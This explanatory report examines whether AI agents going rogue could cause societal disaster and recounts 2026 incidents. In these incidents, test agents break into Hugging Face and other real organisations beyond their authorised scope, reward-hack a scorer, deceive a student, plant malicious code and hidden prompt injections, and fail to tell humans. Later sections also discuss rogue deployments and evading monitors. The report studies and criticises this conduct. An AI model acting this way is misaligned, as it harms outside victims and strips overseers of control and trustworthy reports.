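# Could AI agents going rogue at scale cause a disaster for society, and what would it require?

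## What counts as rogue agents, scale and disaster

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Companies use them to write software, run experiments and test the security of networks. In the spring and summer of 2026, some agents broke into the systems of outside organisations although nobody had told them to. The most widely reported case was an attack by agents of the AI company OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents strengthened an old worry that agents acting against the intentions of the people who run them could cause a disaster for society. People disagree about this partly because they use "rogue" for anything from a program that cheats on a test to a machine uprising, and "disaster" for anything from a data theft to human extinction.

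### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line (a window in which typed text runs programs), to take many steps towards a goal on its own. A chatbot replies to a message with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task.

The computer scientist Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a program that prompts a language model in a loop. The program sends the model the goal and a record of events so far, and the model returns a next step. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. On a long task, the record grows until it confuses the model or no longer fits into its input. To avoid this, programmers have the main loop start a second loop with a short, fresh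 prompt that covers only one step. The second loop can split its own work in the same way, so one request from one operator can start many agents.

An AI agent's failure can cause harm directly, with no chance for a person to step in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this point in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They also warn of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same underlying model. At the time of their review, there was little evidence of this from agents in real use.

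### How training for success can teach cheating

The most mundane reason an agent might do something nobody asked for is how it was trained. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by having it attempt each of a set of tasks many times, and a program or a human grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that behaviour that led to a high score becomes more likely. If an attempt scored well only because of a gap in the grading, training strengthens that behaviour too. Getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

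Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human graders that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. Training can also go wrong when the score is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Penalizing cheating is an unreliable fix, since the model may learn to produce outputs that get past the monitor without doing the task.

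A chatbot that takes a shortcut can at worst give a misleading answer, but an agent with a command line can edit the test, search for the answer key, or break into the machine that stores the key. Most reward hacking is far more trivial than a break-in, and much of it harms nobody outside the developer's laboratory. It still gives an agent a motive for forbidden actions, even if the agent isn't hostile.

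### What "rogue" means

A rogue agent is one that knowingly acts outside what its operator authorised, even if it is pursuing the task it was given. One critic of the term, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that Anthropic's agents, in one of the summer's incidents, were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The objection is fair about the goal, since an agent that hacks its reward is still working on its assigned task. It is weaker about the method, because an instruction to achieve a goal does not authorise every way of achieving it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems, though no one had specifically authorised those actions.

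Whether an agent knowingly broke a limit can be judged from observable evidence, such as the reasoning it writes out as it works or the steps it takes to hide an action. Bengio and colleagues similarly define deception and related capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. "Knowingly" therefore doesn't imply that the agent is conscious, feels hatred or wants power. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. An agent that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise has made an error rather than knowingly broken a limit, even if the damage is the same. Investigators often struggle to tell the two apart because they have only the records to go on.

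### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

News reports tend to use one name for very different events. Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four types in the essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026).

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day. Sourbut estimates that such crime costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but still judges it "largely manageable". That is a useful baseline for break-ins by agents, which are not a new kind of harm merely because an agent carries them out.

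Breaking out means leaving a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. An agent with ordinary internet access can break into a company without leaving any sandbox, and an agent can leave a sandbox without then interfering with other systems. By October 2026, agents had both broken out of sandboxes and broken into companies.

When an agent breaks out, its commands may reach machines across the internet, but the model that produces them usually still runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can stop it. After a full escape, the developer could no longer do so. In infiltration from inside, the model would stay on the developer's servers but be put to work without the developer's knowledge. Sourbut classed both as hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

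*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the clearest account of how these two work. A rogue deployment here means a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. (Redwood's own definition also includes any other use of a model without its safety measures, such as use by a thief.) In an external rogue deployment, which resembles full escape, the model weights leave the data centre and run on hardware the developer does not control, where someone or something can also train away the model's safe behaviour. In an internal rogue deployment, the model runs unmonitored on the developer's own machines. An agent doing research on a computer that holds its own weights might start an unmonitored copy of itself with about twenty lines of code.

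Redwood Research expected rogue internal deployments to be harder to prevent than a model's weights being copied out of the company. A simple cap on uploads could catch a file as large as the weights, but no equally simple measure catches the misuse of internal computers. Rogue internal deployments should be easier to end, though, because the company knows where its data centre is and can shut it down.

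### People who use agents to do harm

When a criminal gang sets agents to rob a bank, specialists call it misuse rather than rogue behaviour, because the gang is the operator and authorised the robbery. Misuse can do as much damage as anything described above, but it requires different defences. Keeping models away from criminals doesn't stop a model from exceeding what an honest company authorised it to do.

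Some cases fall between misuse and agents going rogue. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them turns against its own user. The operator authorised none of it, but a person planned the harm, so misuse is the better label. Misuse can also lead to loss of control if a person releases an agent on purpose and then cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this route to loss of control alongside the actions of AI systems themselves. Such overlaps lend some support to the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research at OpenAI, which proposes dropping the distinction. Redwood Research also pointed out that protection against disloyal employees and outside hackers might stop most scheming by AI systems of roughly human ability. But the distinction is essential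 for judging whether agents would cause a disaster without anyone wanting one, because criminals' success with AI is weak evidence of what agents do when nobody has asked for a crime.

### How much harm makes a disaster

A societal-level disaster is harm that reaches many people through deaths, injuries, lost essential services or very large economic damage. One law puts numbers near its lower edge. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the largest AI models, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

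- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind. The first kind is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is mainly misuse. The other two fit rogue agents closely. The second is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is a model evading its developer's or user's control. The statute sets a much lower bar for incidents that developers must report, and a loss of control that causes a single bodily injury can meet it.

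The threshold is only a minimum for societal disaster, since a severe rail accident can injure more than 50 people without disrupting a country. The wording also fits some disasters badly. A week without card payments might be ruinous for millions of people but only partly count as deaths, injuries or property loss, and ten thousand small thefts by separate agents might not count as one incident. Still, the figures exclude many ordinary security breaches, such as a break-in by an agent that leaves one company with some lost data and a month of repairs. Human extinction is the most extreme case, and it differs from even a terrible disaster because nobody is left to recover. Between the threshold and extinction, disasters range from a regional blackout with dozens of deaths to the collapse of services across a continent, and an argument that agents could cause the smallest of these does not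 show that they could cause the largest.

Scale therefore means both the number of agents at work and the number of people they harm. Redwood Research connected the two by arguing that causing a catastrophe is hard, so an AI system not far above human ability would need to take a great many actions to do it. Each supervised action is a chance to catch the system, but a rogue deployment removes the supervision. Even ten specialised chips running for an hour might allow thousands of unsupervised steps towards securing a longer-lasting deployment. The argument assumes that there is no short cut to catastrophe, though Redwood notes one possible exception, which is that an AI system might need only a few actions to sabotage the training of its successors.

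### Loss of control

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, among the founders of computing, already worried that machines might escape human control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes cases in which people do regain control, and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a plan for containing such incidents on it.

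Others draw the boundary elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues focus on AI systems that actively undermine control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases where people passively hand over control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

Loss of control and disaster can each occur without the other. Copies of a model might run on rented servers for months, beyond anyone's control, without doing anything significant. Agents might also wreck a payment system within an hour, then be shut down permanently by an engineer. Some experts consider the severe scenarios implausible, while others see a real prospect of extinction. They disagree about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems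 posed no immediate risk of this kind. That judgement predates the summer's incidents, but the Singapore document, from August, still reported evidence of component capabilities but none that existing systems could cause a full loss of control.

### Six conditions for a disaster

Bengio and colleagues name three factors behind loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to act on it. Using six narrower conditions makes it easier to compare an incident with an experiment or a written scenario. These six are not an established standard, and other divisions would be defensible.

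| Condition | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Something in its training or task leads an agent to take forbidden actions. | An agent whose score depends only on passing tests rewrites the tests. |
| Access | The agent has, or can get, the connections and permissions to do damage. | An agent that manages cloud servers holds passwords that a customer-service chatbot lacks. |
| Numbers | Enough agents misbehave to do a large amount of harmful work. | Ten thousand copies of one model take the same forbidden shortcut in the same week. |
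| Persistence | The agents keep running after people try to stop them. | Engineers shut down an agent and discover a working copy on a server abroad. |
| Weak oversight | People fail to notice, or notice too late to act. | Nobody reads the record of a weekend's work until Monday. |
| A route to broad harm | The agents' actions reach something on which many people depend. | Agents corrupt the software that several hospitals use to order medicines. |

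"Motive" here means a tendency in behaviour, whatever its origin. Not every disaster needs all six in equal measure. Agents that do their damage in an hour need little persistence, and a single agent may be enough if its position is critical enough.

The conditions are also not independent, because rising capability makes several of them easier to meet at once. Early evidence reviewed by Bengio and colleagues suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their feedback, which is relevant to motive. Agents that are better at hacking can gain more access, and competition pushes companies to give useful agents more permissions. Hacking skill also helps agents persist, while oversight is weaker when models can tell a test from real use. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in December that the ability to detect a loss of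 control had not kept pace with what the models could do. Capability also helps defenders, for example when one AI system monitors another, and some conditions, such as how many hospitals rely on the same software, don't depend on capability alone.

This dependence affects any estimate of the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions had a one-in-ten chance of holding. If they were independent, all six would hold together one time in a million. If a single jump in capability, itself with a one-in-ten chance, brought about all six, the figure would be one in ten. The real figure depends on how strongly the conditions are correlated, which nobody has yet measured.

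## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. They ran their own commands on its servers, took passwords and copied private files. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from two documents published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on the break-in and its causes. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

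### Message boards in May, warnings in June and July

The first signs appeared in training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files but blocked the agent's internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent could reach little besides Artifactory, a server program from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages. It tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file it needed for its task, so it left a note on the server asking any agent that found the file to upload it.

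From 13 May, more agents came across such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but it had given them a shared login to the server, so they could write to each other without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, some had also found a flaw that gave them internet access, partly by using tips on the board.

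According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled the trouble in July did not know about the board or its significance, and in late August OpenAI was still reviewing how that had happened.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By then, agents had held administrator rights over Artifactory for a day.

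Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Responders found evidence of the administrator-level break-in on 5 July, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then brought up a rebuilt version with the known vulnerabilities fixed, which incidentally erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the server, but the agents resumed the same kind of task with the same habits and had a new message board within two days.

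### From a request for help to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified software flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

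On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered how to leave messages on the rebuilt server and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

The agents got back onto the internet through another flaw in Artifactory, which its developer had not known about. On 9 July they took over a test application that somebody else was running at the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, another agent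 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board at the time, over 90% joined quickly. That rate is little evidence of how agents that never saw the board would have behaved. If the "tens of thousands" of agents that OpenAI launched means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them ever used the board, and most of those that did were stuck on impossible tasks.

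At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model or its owner. It had detected the intrusion partly with AI and also needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender's questions about an attack from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished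 the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on OpenAI's internal network, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords during its clean-up. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

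### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets at Hugging Face and took complete control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They also collected passwords and keys for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They altered one private code repository and proposed the change, but the proposal was closed and the change never reached the live service.

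Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. But as the blogger Dubach rightly warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, finding nothing suspicious in the logs that people reviewed does not prove that nothing happened.

Besides the application at Modal, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that agents had entered with exposed credentials during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage.

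The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research machines and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. This activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. But it finally alerted OpenAI, which might otherwise have taken even longer to connect the agents with Hugging Face.

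### Why a test led to an attack on another company

The agents had a narrow motive, and several steps led them to Hugging Face. The first was that they were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI allowed them to reason, the more likely they were to use the board.

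Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit it, because some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. An agent that had already seen its flag by the forbidden route called itself "poisoned", because its own record would show how it had obtained the flag.

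So the agents set out to fool the scorer. Some tried to swap their target program for one they could break, and others looked for ways to interfere with the scoring. Both approaches required knowing how the scorer worked, and the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how.

This differs from OpenAI's first explanation, in July, that the models broke in to obtain the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

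| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

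The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives are often hard to tell apart because an agent might want old records for either purpose. Still, when they spoke to Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators were firm that the main reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked "so they could trick it".

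The whole effort was based on a mistake. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its flag, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the flag the group had worked out on the first night. OpenAI said the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

### Why agents joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds

Judging by their written reasoning, many of the agents almost certainly recognised the limits of their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

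In rare cases, scruples led an agent to hold back. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it that way, though it kept using its other stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher from a hijacked account to request a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

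No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

Training partly explains the agents' behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that it had been rewarding this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the page had no control for setting one. The agent discovered that its browser ran with unusually high privileges, used them to take over the machine and changed the time directly, for which it received a positive reward. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

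Agents also encouraged one another on the message board. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" and set a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to unapproved channels. Many agents treated requests on the board much like instructions from a user.

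### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent joined with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a far larger budget. The founder sent it notes, and the new agent took charge. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate work instead of handling everything itself. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, dividing it into "lanes" and assigning agents to each.

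Nobody had designed this organisation, and it worked unevenly. Agents posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Some complained that others overwrote their work or ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages.

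Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, an agent might crash its own target program to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If none did, the agent had no way to restore the original. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One volunteer agreed to try something that might crash its machine and promised to report back. It never posted again, and within minutes the other agents were warning each other not to repeat the test.

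Agents recruiting others for experiments could be insistent. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had agreed to, another replied that the reluctant agent was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds, adding "please honor commit". The reluctant agent appears to have given in. But there were limits to what agents would risk for each other. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments calculated the danger to its own task and removed its own set-up minutes before submitting.

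Wijk and colleagues describe such behaviour as altruism towards peers, and the agents' own reasoning sometimes uses the word. But much of it has a simpler explanation, which is that an agent that expected to fail had little to lose. One volunteer with a large remaining budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Volunteering made new kinds of experiment possible. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer treats that answer, but it can arrange for the result to reach the rest of the group.

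Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a similarly able agent working alone probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer during the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back, and the extra visits changed the findings considerably. On the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and could match 99 of them to an agent in that set, so their count of the agents that took part is probably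 sound.

OpenAI set the scope, however. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters. The company could also redact non-public information, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

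The more unusual weakness is that AI did most of the reading. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that the agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they might have missed more convincing ones.

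The main outline does not depend on any of this, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs before it knew who was responsible. Claims that the agents rarely did something, such as try to deceive humans, are less well supported, because an AI reader that missed or excused such cases would also have reported few of them.

### A badly configured test, or rogue AI?

The press used the word "rogue" within a day, as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). In its own disclosure, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

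Sceptics of the word "rogue" have a good deal of evidence. OpenAI told the agents to hack, switched off the filters that would have restrained them and gave many of them tasks that nobody could complete. It let some of them work far longer than its products allow. It also connected a supposedly sealed environment to a server that could reach the internet, and ignored a warning. The attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had made a few of these choices differently. Dubach argues that explanations that look only at the model are weak because they leave out the security, tools and identity checks around it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

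In follow-up experiments, OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of a commercial product. In preliminary trials, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events.

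These circumstances explain how the agents got the opportunity, and some explain why they were tempted, but OpenAI had not authorised what they did. The instructions permitted the agents to exploit one specified flaw in one target and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found the instructions clear on this point. The agents' reasoning, published in August, counts heavily against Fortune's suggestion in July that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating. Agents that write that an attack is out of scope and then carry it out are rogue, even if their goal is mundane. OpenAI said the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" and called the incident a "warning shot".

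The sceptics' strongest argument is that such attacks should be rarer elsewhere. An office assistant with ordinary safeguards is in a different position from these agents, so the 90% joining rate should not be applied to it. But the hundredfold reduction is OpenAI's own early figure from one kind of test, and running a hundred times as many agents could cancel it out. The configuration errors are also not especially unusual. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so agents will keep encountering impossible tasks, sometimes on badly secured networks.

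### Which of the six conditions were met

The agents had both motive and access. Their aim of passing a test was enough to lead to a serious crime, and they gained nearly all of their access themselves, starting from an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed.

OpenAI's oversight was weak for weeks. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI began to stop them only on 19 July, more than three weeks after its responders had first seen the message board. Hugging Face, which had no access to the agents' reasoning, spotted the attack within days. OpenAI states that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so a better test would be a kind of misconduct it has not seen before. OpenAI has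 since set out a policy for reporting such incidents.

Several hundred agents sharing their discoveries were enough to overwhelm one technology company's defences in a weekend. The attack is not evidence that the same number could do this to a hundred companies at once. All the agents belonged to one developer, which could stop them all at once.

The agents mostly lacked persistence. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators reported that any had copied a model's weights elsewhere. When the leading coordinators stopped on 12 July, activity fell sharply, and nothing replaced them at the same scale. But some of their work survived. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent would not have undone the break-in while such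 material remained on a shared server. OpenAI's clean-up on 20 July included removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The agents had no worked-out way to cause broad harm and showed no sign of looking for one. Nobody has reported an injury, a lost essential service or damage anywhere near California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. However, the agents gained a foothold in a company whose models and software many others download, and one agent held a key that could have deleted running machines. They were restrained largely because destruction would not have helped them pass ExploitGym. Cotra later estimated how close the incident had come to an AI takeover. To cause harm on the scale of a disaster, these agents would have needed at least a different goal or a more critical target, and probably a way to survive being switched off.

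## Test agents that targeted real people and organisations at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, two more organisations discovered that agents in their hacking tests had attacked outsiders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its incidents by searching old records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, caught its agents while they were attacking. Neither organisation's incidents involved a large group of cooperating agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. At both organisations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was responsible for the conduct that most worried investigators.

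### An attempt to plant malicious code

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of these actions came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a real project called myNetwork. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email domain also appeared in the range's network records, and the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of its target. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through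 software the victim trusts. The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a code change that it described as a fix for a crash but that would have installed malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and publicly warned the developer. The agent edited its code to look harmless and denied the accusation. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had independently checked the change. The blogger Willison (2026) quoted the agent's summarised reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with AI agents, and that their replies made him doubt his own conclusion.

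The agent also emailed two developers under invented names and hid a prompt injection for AI coding assistants in a GitHub post. It left the next AI agent a fake notice that the code change had been approved. Elsewhere on GitHub, an agent offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. AISI was testing these agents separately, but later agents found the accounts and used them.

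### Open internet, missing filters and the wrong prompt

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents therefore did not need to break out of anything to reach real targets, and none tried to leave the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. Like OpenAI, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. These conditions were permissive, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under them, but five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs.

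A mistake in the prompts contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, AISI gave agents on the harder range the prompt written for the easier one, which led them to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, which fits what happened at OpenAI. But the wrong prompt can't explain every case, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

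AISI's broader explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task and kept looking for a way to do so. Nobody had told it to deceive people, but AISI had not prohibited deception either, because it had not thought such an instruction necessary for models that developers had already trained to behave well.

### A student, a cautious developer and a network alarm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security software flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

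The response was fast, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time, and the alarm went off only because the agent tried to hide in a way that was easy to notice.

People outside AISI protected the software project. Demir used Claude to help examine the suspicious code and ran it in his own sandbox, which the agent briefly gained access to. The developer then rejected the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that several attempts nearly succeeded and that their failure depended on human vigilance. AISI no longer provides open internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

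### Three organisations, then a fourth

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. The models did not break through a barrier to reach it, so ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) overstates what they did to get out.

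In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real but continued.

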